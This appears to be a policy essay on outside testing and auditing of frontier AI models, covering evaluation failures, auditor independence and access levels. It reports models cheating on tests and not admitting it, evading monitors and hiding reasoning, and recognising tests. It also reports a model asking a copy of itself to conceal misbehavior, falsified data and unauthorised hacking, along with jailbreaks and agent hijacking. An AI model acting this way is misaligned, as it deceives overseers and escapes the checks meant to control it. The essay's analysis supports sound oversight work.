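METR still judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of other models in software and research work, and that it couldn't fully automate AI research. METR's own measurement had failed, so it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI, the developer, had shared.

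Cheating by models is now a general problem for assessors. AISI reports that every model it has checked for cheating attempted it, and that the models didn't reliably admit it when asked. In July, *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) reported a cheating rate of 12.6 percent for Sol on AISI's hacking tests. An assessor who misses the cheating may report an ability that the model doesn't have.

### How METR judged the developer's evidence

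METR had earlier reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and it did some similar work on Sol. OpenAI gave METR the model's written reasoning, answers to a questionnaire about risk, and accounts of incidents inside the company. Some were alarming, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior.

METR found this partly reassuring. OpenAI had caught the misbehavior and told METR about it, so METR thought the company would probably also catch something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. This may be true of clumsy misbehavior, but a model skilled enough to plan something worse might also be better at hiding it.

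METR similarly said it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less often, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It argued that no ordinary test before release could rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

About ten weeks later, Astra fitted the description worryingly well. It misbehaved much less than Sol on most of OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI also found that its written reasoning revealed less about its misbehavior and that it could sometimes evade monitors when told to. OpenAI thinks Astra is better aligned, meaning that it more reliably does what people intend. That may well be right, but the low rate of misbehavior isn't enough to show it.

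### Whether findings lead to changes

An outside finding matters most if it leads a developer to fix something. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has described working with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before models are widely used. His account appears in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

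The department's best evidence concerns *universal jailbreaks*, general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. AISI's testers took minutes to find one in an earlier generation of models and several hours in a later generation, about 40 times as long. They still found some weakness in every system they tested.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers had their own reasons to strengthen their safeguards and might have done so without AISI. The department is also describing the success of its own institute. A convincing case would identify the flaw, show that the developer hadn't known about it, and trace the change that followed. AISI shares some of its findings only with the developer, so there may be convincing cases the public can't see.

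The changes that followed the July incident are easier to trace, but they mostly concern testing. OpenAI promised to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, internet access, reduced safeguards and monitoring. On October 1, AISI described changes to its own security.

Outside findings can also help people other than the developer, whether or not the developer acts on them. After AISI tested two newer OpenAI models in the autumn, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organizations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks done in 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

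### Models that recognize a test

A model may notice that a task looks artificial. The test will then understate the danger if the model behaves better because it thinks someone is watching, or overstate it if the model takes more risks because it thinks nothing is real.

In one simulation by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 41 percent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51 percent at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehavior was not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

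AISI had the opposite worry about its supply-chain test, that Astra might have attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nothing was real. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked only in those cases, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. However, models in earlier incidents had wrongly claimed that parts of the real world were simulated and then attacked them. A model that misbehaves only when it believes it is in a simulation is still dangerous if it can't tell simulations from the real world.

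One response is to exclude the runs in which a model mentions being tested. When OpenAI did this with its simulated coding tasks, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This helps only if the model writes down its suspicions. AISI found that models often cheated without discussing it in their reasoning, and they could presumably recognize a test without saying so too.

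Assessors can also make their tests more realistic, though this is hard. In April, AISI described an experiment in which it put an AI agent in a sealed test environment and took steps to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research.

### Three days to test a model

Apollo had three days to test Astra. On two of those days, it could run large numbers of tests while seeing the model's reasoning. Apollo cited the short testing period and the model's recognition of tests as reasons not to read much into its results.

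A few days may be too short for even one serious attempt. AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, simulates the well-defended network of a company that does sensitive research. Astra's median successful run there took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An assessor with three days could start many runs at once, but would have little time to study the results, fix a mistake in the setup and try again.

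Developers' own checks can be shorter still. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes Anthropic's 24-hour review before it let more of its staff use Mythos as an agent. The most concerning behavior appeared only later, during monitored internal use.

Building the tests takes much longer than running them. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy cyber range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

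The result was still informative because Zero Energy had much stronger defenses than the network AISI used in April, and AISI had not planted a way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* explains that the April test of Claude Mythos Preview used a small, weakly defended network. But AISI can now use Zero Energy to show whether the next model is better at breaking in only by comparing speed and cost.

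The conditions also favored the models. AISI had removed the models' safeguards and turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. Nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems too easily. The NCSC therefore warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. But AISI thinks better tools or larger budgets might have produced stronger results.

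### Who can do the work, and what it costs

OpenAI's system card for Astra describes tests by at least five outside bodies. AISI and Irregular tested the model's hacking ability or its behavior during hacking tasks, Apollo looked for deception, and SecureBio, a non-profit, tested the model's knowledge of biology. Gray Swan, a company, tested whether hidden instructions in a document or web page could hijack the model. Most of these bodies specialize, so a developer that lost one might struggle to replace it.

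There is no official count of qualified assessors. Illinois won't license auditors, and by mid-November California hadn't designated any of the verifiers its new law allows. Requiring assessments of every large developer would quickly show how many organizations can do the work, but it could also leave developers waiting for the same few specialists.

When developers rely on the same few assessors, one assessor's mistake can affect several developers. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that a misconfigured test had connected OpenAI's models to the internet. The target's made-up name happened to match a real website, and a model broke into that site. Irregular also reported related incidents involving other AI companies' models in the same test environment.

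Computing was a small part of the cost of testing OpenAI's models on Zero Energy. A typical run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000, far less than the salaries of the people who spent five months building the range. Brundage and colleagues expect their least demanding audit to cost $300,000 or more, but even then the shortage of skilled people is probably a bigger obstacle than the price.

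Limiting computing power to save money can also make results misleading. AISI found that models do better when testers let them use more computing power on each task, and that the amount allowed changes how fast progress appears to be. An assessor with a tight budget might therefore repeat Larkspur's mistake of allowing a single attempt, and report a reassuringly low figure.

### What a yearly audit can say

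METR published its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in late June 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about two weeks before AISI announced its results (timing from TRT Haber, *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). Sol failed Zero Energy every time, while both newer models succeeded in every run they completed. A July report that OpenAI's best public model couldn't break into such a network would have been correct, but badly out of date by September.

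The product can also change while the model stays the same. On September 29, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", a new kind of always-on agent that uses Astra. Such an agent has more chances to go wrong than one that runs only when asked a question.

An audit of a company's conduct would stay useful for longer than a test of what a model can do, because a habit such as skipping required tests is likely to carry over to the next model. The Illinois audit mainly examines conduct, so its yearly schedule is less of a problem.

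Old test results for a closed model also give some warning of what criminals may later be able to run without any safeguards, even if the developer has replaced that model by then. AISI estimated in July that models whose weights anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The NCSC expects downloadable models with abilities like Astra's during 2027.

### Reviews after events and continuous monitoring

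A law could require a new review whenever something important changes. For Larkspur, the triggers might include:

- releasing a new model or starting to use one widely inside the company;
- giving a model new tools or permission to act without approval;
- a large rise in its score on a dangerous task;
- weakening a safeguard, or finding that its monitoring program missed something;
- any incident in which a model acted outside its instructions.

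This would send scarce assessors in when the risk has changed. It also fits Brundage and colleagues' proposal that an audit's findings should lapse once its assumptions no longer hold. But somebody has to notice the event and admit that it counts. Larkspur would have an incentive to call a rise in its model's score small, so a numerical threshold or a specific event would work better than a duty to report "significant" changes.

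The Institute for Security and Technology goes further, arguing that testing before release is still necessary but that control should depend more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and requiring fresh authorization over time. The behavior that Anthropic saw only after its 24-hour review supports this view, as does the AISI incident, which took place over three days during a routine test.

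OpenAI already monitors much of Astra's public use. Its monitoring program reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation if the model seems to be doing something dangerous that the user didn't ask for. An outside assessor could test how often the program catches planted misbehavior and review its totals each month. But OpenAI says the program may miss things or act too late. For some requests from other companies' software, it also can't connect the steps into one record or stop the model automatically.

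Continuous monitoring depends on being able to tell what a model is doing, which OpenAI found harder with Astra than with Sol. It would also require assessors to have access for longer than they usually do. For both reasons, it works better as a supplement to pre-release testing than as a replacement.

### Whether to wait for better methods

Opponents of compulsory assessment have a reasonable case for waiting. METR couldn't determine whether Sol's horizon was 11 hours or more than 270 hours. Apollo found little misbehavior in Astra but couldn't say what this meant. Bad tests can also harm outsiders, as AISI and Irregular discovered. A legal duty would multiply the number of tests before there were enough people to run them safely.

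But methods improve partly because assessors use them on new models. AISI built a test from its accident in July and used it to find a serious weakness in Astra before Astra's release in September. It probably couldn't have built the same test by waiting, because nobody had yet seen a model invent people to get malicious code approved. METR's failed measurement was also useful because it showed other assessors how much their results could depend on how they treated cheating.

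Developers agreed to all of this, so it doesn't show that a law was necessary. The case for a law rests on developers who refuse to cooperate or give assessors too little time. Under a voluntary system, assessors would hardly see these developers' models and so would learn the least about them.

Testing is still immature, but on balance that is a better reason to avoid fixed pass marks than to avoid compulsory assessment. A law could require developers to give qualified assessors access for a minimum period, and require the assessors to publish how they ran each test, how they treated cheating by the model, and how often the model seemed to recognize that it was being tested. It could also require secure test environments and apply first to the few largest developers, so that there would be enough competent assessors to meet demand.

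Such a law would have to cover cases where the assessor can't tell whether a model is dangerous. If the developer could release the model as though it had passed, it would benefit from models that are hard to test. If uncertainty always blocked a release, assessors might stop almost every new model. As a compromise, the law could let the developer release the model to a small group of users, with close monitoring, while the assessor kept working. The developer would lose some sales, which would give it a reason to make its next model easier to assess.

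## Can an assessor paid by the developer be independent?

Outside testing helps the public only if assessors report what they find. In Illinois, California and most voluntary arrangements, the developer chooses the assessor, pays the bill and decides whom to hire next time. Unless a law guarantees access, the developer also decides what the assessor can see. An assessor who writes a harsh report could lose the customer and any chance to examine its next model.

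A developer can get a flattering report without anyone lying. Suppose a developer called Larkspur interviews two assessors, both of whom would publish whatever they found. One would give Larkspur's model good tools and ten attempts at each hacking exercise, while the other would give it basic tools and a single attempt. Larkspur hires the second, which accurately reports that the model solved 38 percent of the exercises. If other developers choose the same way, lenient assessors will get more business than strict ones.

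It is hard to tell how often this happens, because outsiders seldom know what a better report would have contained. Pollution is an exception, since someone else can measure emissions from the same chimney again.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the best experiment on this question, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked for two years with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test whether auditors would report differently if the factories they audited no longer hired and paid them (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

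Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed inaccurate reports.

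Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

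- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

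Near the end, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system, where auditors weren't expecting it. Those auditors had reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The colleges found that 59 percent did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, presumably because such readings were legal and unlikely to attract attention.

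| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement can't have come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

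The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, gives the reduction as 28 percent. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants and was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

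The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants therefore had little reason to fear an honest report of a small violation.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors could accept higher pay without reporting more accurately. If re-checks were the only change, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, and random assignment alone wouldn't stop them from taking bribes.

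Tentative estimates put the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor and the plant pays a fixed price. The polluter can therefore still pay for the audit without choosing the auditor.

### What carries over to a few AI developers

The same audit firms in Gujarat behaved differently when the plants they audited could no longer choose or pay them. This effect of incentives is the main lesson, and it should apply to AI. But Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, while in AI a few developers rely on a few specialist assessors.

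An AI assessor probably faces more financial pressure than a Gujarat audit team did. A Gujarat team could work for up to 15 plants a year, so losing one was bearable. An AI assessor that lost OpenAI or Anthropic might struggle to find another customer of the same size. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. Investors paid one agency, and the companies themselves paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

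A market with few assessors can also help, because an assessor with a valuable reputation has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues agree but think recent American history shows that reputation isn't enough without oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

A simple lottery would work badly for frontier AI. It might send a biology specialist to test Larkspur's hacking model. If officials drew only from qualified hacking specialists, there might be only two or three to choose from, and Larkspur would soon have dealt with all of them. Assessors also need time to learn how a company works, so it would make sense to assign them for longer than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex audits.

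Re-checks are harder still to use for AI. If a pollution auditor reports half the pollution that a second inspector finds, one of them is probably wrong. But two competent AI assessors can get scores of 38 and 70 percent from the same model, and METR got very different estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon from a single set of results. A bonus for matching the re-check could reward assessors for copying one another's methods, even when those methods are bad.

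A regulator could instead order a narrower check, asking a second assessor to repeat some of the tests under the conditions in the first assessor's report, or to compare a sample of the report's statements with the developer's records. This would catch invented or careless work, but not the choice of easy tests. It would suit compliance audits best, because they deal with questions that have definite answers, such as whether Larkspur's staff ran an exercise before a release date.

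### Hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check those tools for racial and sex bias every year. Employers must post a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor mainly calculates an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to stop using a tool with a ratio that low.

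For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer might have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Outsiders couldn't distinguish that employer from one that used no such tool.

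The frontier AI laws are less prone to this problem because they apply above set thresholds for computing and revenue. They are likely to be weaker on audit quality, which a second study examined under Local Law 144.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which appeared in 44 reports by 11 auditors. Three of those auditors produced 56 percent of the reports. Thirteen reports had versions from both 2023 and 2024, and almost all used the same auditor in both years. Employers may have kept the same auditor for convenience or because they liked the results.

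The auditors did publish some unfavorable results. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The law's fixed formula probably helped, since auditors couldn't replace it with a more lenient one. But they still had a lot of freedom in choosing data, and some audits used randomly generated scores for imaginary applicants. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when it lacked race or sex data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

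The law's definition of independence excludes auditors with a financial stake in the employer or the tool, but the people interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) still disagreed widely about what made an auditor legitimate. They also described great difficulty getting data. The employer hires the auditor, but the software vendor often holds the data, and the law puts no duty on the vendor.

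City officials then did little to check the results. They reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the State Comptroller's office found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, 75 percent never reached the right department. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, but until it acts on them, careless auditors face little risk of being caught.

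### Online platforms and company accounts

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year, at their own expense. The platform chooses the auditor, and management consulting firms have entered the market, as *Auditing Work* notes.

The Act restricts the auditor's relationship with the platform more than Illinois does. The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before it, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterward. After ten consecutive years, the platform needs a new auditor. As in Illinois, the fee may not depend on the result.

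These rules prevent an auditor from giving a platform a lenient report in return for a consulting contract the next month. But an auditor can keep the same client for ten years, so the annual audit fee can itself be a reason to be lenient. The platform can also replace a strict auditor sooner. The European Commission partly offsets this pressure, because it can investigate a platform whatever the audit concluded and fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

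Financial auditing has a longer history. Before 2002, American accounting firms largely policed one another through peer review. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and it approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put the auditors of public companies under a non-profit oversight board. The board decides who may audit, investigates misconduct and sets fines. The Act also restricts the other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit.

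Congress still lets companies choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of making companies change auditors regularly, but the Act didn't require it. As of 2013, the researchers knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

The board's inspectors reported serious deficiencies in roughly four in ten of the audits they examined from 2022 to 2024. Inspectors tend to choose riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Nobody carried out comparable public inspections before 2002, so these figures can't be used to measure how much the board has improved auditing. They show that licensed, experienced auditors with settled standards still make many mistakes, and that someone has to check for them. AI assessors have neither settled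 standards nor a body that inspects their work.

### Who pays AI assessors now

AI assessors depend on developers to different degrees. METR is a non-profit funded by donations. It has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models. OpenAI gave it free use worth about $400,000 for the Hugging Face investigation. Apollo Research also started on donations and has done joint research with OpenAI. Irregular is a company that raised $80 million from investors in 2025, so it needs paying customers, and developers are the obvious ones.

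A reader of a system card usually can't find out what the developer paid or gave the outside evaluators. SB 53 requires large developers to report how involved the evaluators were in assessing a model, but not what they received.

An evaluator that refuses developers' fees still has a conflict of interest, because without access to their new models it has little to offer donors. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that evaluators have told Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She wonders what they avoid saying. Her account is secondhand, and she doesn't name the evaluators or describe a finding that anyone left out.

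Assessors who depend on a developer's goodwill do sometimes publish awkward findings. METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's unusually high rate of cheating, and Apollo did not find GPT-6 Astra's good behavior reassuring. OpenAI can't have welcomed either conclusion. But the public doesn't know what else these assessors might have published.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking for standards to protect independence. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want developers to admit several groups of evaluators and give them the same access as in-house safety staff. If three groups test the same model, a group that leaves out a serious problem risks embarrassment if another reports it. This could substitute for Gujarat's re-checks, provided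 the developer doesn't choose three lenient groups.

### Comparing the remedies

The remedies change different parts of the relationship between developer and assessor. Illinois and California have mostly adopted remedies that still let the developer choose and pay its assessor.

| Remedy | How it works | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of fees and conflicts | Readers can judge how much the assessor depends on the developer | Auditor must disclose conflicts of interest | IVOs must report on their funding |
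| Cooling-off period | People can't audit work they recently did for the developer | Not part of the independence rule | 12 months |
| Assignment by the state | The developer can't pick a lenient assessor or drop a strict one | No | No |
| Pooled levy | Developers pay into a fund, which pays assessors | No | No |
| Accreditation | An assessor can lose the right to work | No | Auditor register from 2029; IVO designation |
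| Liability for negligent audits | A careless assessor has to pay for harm | Penalty clause covers developers | Agency can refer auditors to the Attorney General |

Disclosing fees is easy and worth doing, but it is a weak remedy by itself. It was well known in Gujarat that the plants paid the auditors, yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Disclosure helps only if readers can act on it, for instance by ignoring an assessor that gets most of its income from one developer.

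A cooling-off period deals with personal loyalties. California's covers people who move from a developer to an auditing firm, but an auditor who hopes to work for the developer later may be just as reluctant to offend it. A cooling-off period for auditors who join developers would also be useful. However, long cooling-off periods would shrink an already small pool of experts and might discourage people from becoming auditors.

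If the state assigned assessors, developers could not shop for a lenient one. But officials could send a hostile assessor to a company they disliked. Choosing assessors at random from a published list of specialists would limit this risk, and developers could have the right to object to an assessor with a real conflict of interest.

A levy paid into a shared fund would separate the developer's payment from the assessor's income. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, favors pooled funding because she fears a repeat of the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding. Contributions would have to be compulsory, or a developer could respond to a bad report by withdrawing its money. Assessors would still have a reason to please Larkspur if it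 could choose which of them the fund paid.

The value of accreditation depends on how well the auditors' work is checked. Gujarat certified its auditors and could remove them, but under the old system few had reason to expect a second visit to check their work. California's agency will also have the power to remove bad auditors, but it will need staff to reread reports and rerun some of the tests. New York City shows the risk of officials accepting what companies post without checking it.

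Liability gives assessors a reason to be careful even if no regulator is watching. If Larkspur's assessor had negligently overlooked the model's hacking ability, patients harmed by an attack on a hospital might be able to sue the assessor as well as Larkspur. But a court would need some standard of competent work, and testing methods are still in dispute. One lawsuit might close a small non-profit, though a large accounting firm could insure itself. Assessors might also protect themselves by writing reports too heavily qualified to be useful. For now, a rule against knowingly false or reckless reports would be safer than liability for every mistake.

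Combining assigned auditors, pooled payment and re-checks has the best evidence behind it, but neither state has adopted this combination. Illinois could still do so before its audits begin in 2028. Large developers could pay into a fund, and a state office could assign each developer a qualified auditor for two or three years, then have another auditor re-check part of the work. This would make it much harder for a developer to buy a favorable report. It would help less with model evaluations, because the assigned assessor would still depend on the developer's cooperation unless the law also guaranteed access to the model.

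## How much access do assessors need, and what does it risk?

Even if a state chose Larkspur's assessor and paid it from a shared fund, Larkspur could still control what the assessor saw. An assessor with an ordinary account might learn only that the model refuses to hack, while one who could read the company's email might learn that engineers already knew it was capable of hacking. But an assessor with more access can also do more damage, by leaking a secret or losing control of a model whose safeguards are off.

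### What each kind of access can answer

| Access | What the assessor gets | A question that requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | An ordinary customer's account | Do the safeguards work in the product people actually use? |
| Early use through an interface | An unreleased model, through an API | Is the next model dangerous before customers have it? |
| Safeguards removed | A version that doesn't refuse, with filters off | What could someone do with the model after getting past its safeguards? |
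| Written reasoning | The model's notes to itself as it works | Did the model fail a task on purpose? |
| Weights and internals | The model's inner workings, and the ability to retrain it | Does the model have an ability that it never shows? |
| Training records | Data, logs and saved versions from training | Did training reward the model for deceiving people? |
| Staff and board papers | Interviews, emails and minutes | Who knew about a bad result, and why did the release go ahead? |

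These are in rough order of sensitivity, but assessors don't have to work their way down.

Assessors cannot measure a model's abilities well through an ordinary account. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that safeguards can hide what a model can do, and that usage limits can prevent assessors from running enough tests. If Larkspur's public model refused every hacking exercise, the assessor would not learn what a criminal could do after getting round the refusals. To find out, the assessor needs a *helpful-only* version, which answers requests that the public version would refuse.

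If that version also does badly, its written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, may show why. If the model works out the right attack in its reasoning but then submits a wrong one, its score understates its ability.

A model could also hide an ability without writing anything down. An assessor with full access can check for this by *fine-tuning* the model, or training it a little further, on a few solved hacking exercises. If its score then jumps from 38 to 70 percent, it probably had the ability already, because so few examples are unlikely to have taught it to hack. A thief who stole the weights could bring out the ability in the same way.

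### The argument against black-box testing

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) gave the debate about access its present form in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading companies' models then consisted mainly of entering inputs and studying outputs. Casper and colleagues compare this to judging software without reading or changing its code. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from better access, but that interest doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

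A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so a black-box tester has to guess which ones matter. A *backdoor*, which is harmful behavior that appears only after a particular trigger, can go undetected through many ordinary tests. The tester also can't tell whether a response reflects the model itself or the filters around it. And a developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

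White-box access lets an assessor calculate some things they would otherwise have to guess. *Gradients* measure how a small change in one part of the system would alter the result, so the assessor can use them to keep adjusting an input until a dangerous answer becomes likely. The assessor can also study *activations*, the numbers the model computes while it works, for signs of knowledge that doesn't show up in its answers.

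Casper and colleagues add a category they call *outside-the-box* access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. It lets an assessor look for problems that the developer's tests missed and trace a fault to the decision behind it. They conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had and that audits meant to provide more scrutiny need more access, though they don't claim that every audit needs all of this.

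*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit because it produces evidence of the system's actual behavior, works for any kind of model, and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say, since the minimum can be too little for some questions.

Events in 2026 support both papers. AISI ran GPT-6 Astra without filters and found that it was ready to attack outside software, and this test didn't require access to the weights. But Apollo couldn't tell whether Astra's good behavior was real, because the model so often suspected it was being tested. Studying its internals might help answer that question, though the methods are still young.

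### What developers have allowed

By 2025 several developers allowed more than black-box access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given assessors early *checkpoints* (copies saved during training) of its o3 model, as well as the versions it was preparing to launch.

OpenAI also gave the US government's testing center early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The center used this access to learn how the system was built, and later found two previously unknown security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with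 US CAISI and UK AISI*. This case is better evidence than the British jailbreak figures that outside testing leads to repairs, because it connects particular flaws to a particular fix, although the account is OpenAI's own.

AISI received versions of OpenAI's models with some safeguards lifted, along with internal policies and some access to written reasoning. TMCnet reports that AISI filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports, which led to changes including retraining.

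METR has had deeper access to company records. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR read the unredacted text and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sent written questions and interviewed key employees. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

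Larkspur's reviewer wanted to know how often its monitoring program caught planted sabotage. Outsiders have examined real systems of this kind. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and another spent three weeks working on OpenAI's with a Redwood Research employee. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

Companies that share internal files with assessors can get unwelcome results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that this section of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the size and wording of a staff survey the argument relied on.

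These are some of the best cases. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that assessors often had only black-box access, received information they couldn't verify, and had days rather than weeks to do their work. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Rights and favors

Developers gave nearly all of this access voluntarily. After testing GPT-4, METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, said that to make a reliable judgment it would need to test the final version and fine-tune the model itself. METR later said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had no formal commitments on access from any developer.

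Assessors have few legal rights to access. Illinois auditors will have a right to the materials they need, and the European Commission can demand even a model's weights under Article 92. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give private evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but the Code doesn't define "appropriate" concretely.

Charnock and colleagues suggest a definition with three access levels, which are separate from the AI Assurance Levels for audits:

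- AL1 is black-box use with minimal information, and might suit a minor update.
- AL2 adds limited access to internals and substantial information, for a model that is much more capable than the last.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a very large jump in ability or a release decision that depends on the result.

They match these to three standards that the Code mentions: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Their interpretation doesn't bind the AI Office, but it would still be a useful starting point, because a company that granted AL1 for its most powerful model would at least have to explain why.

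The industry prefers to let developers decide how much access to give. The Frontier Model Forum says developers "may engage third‑party assessors at the times and depths most likely" to produce useful results. In the United States, even the government relies on companies' consent. Semafor reports that officials want companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, under the voluntary framework that the White House has kept secret.

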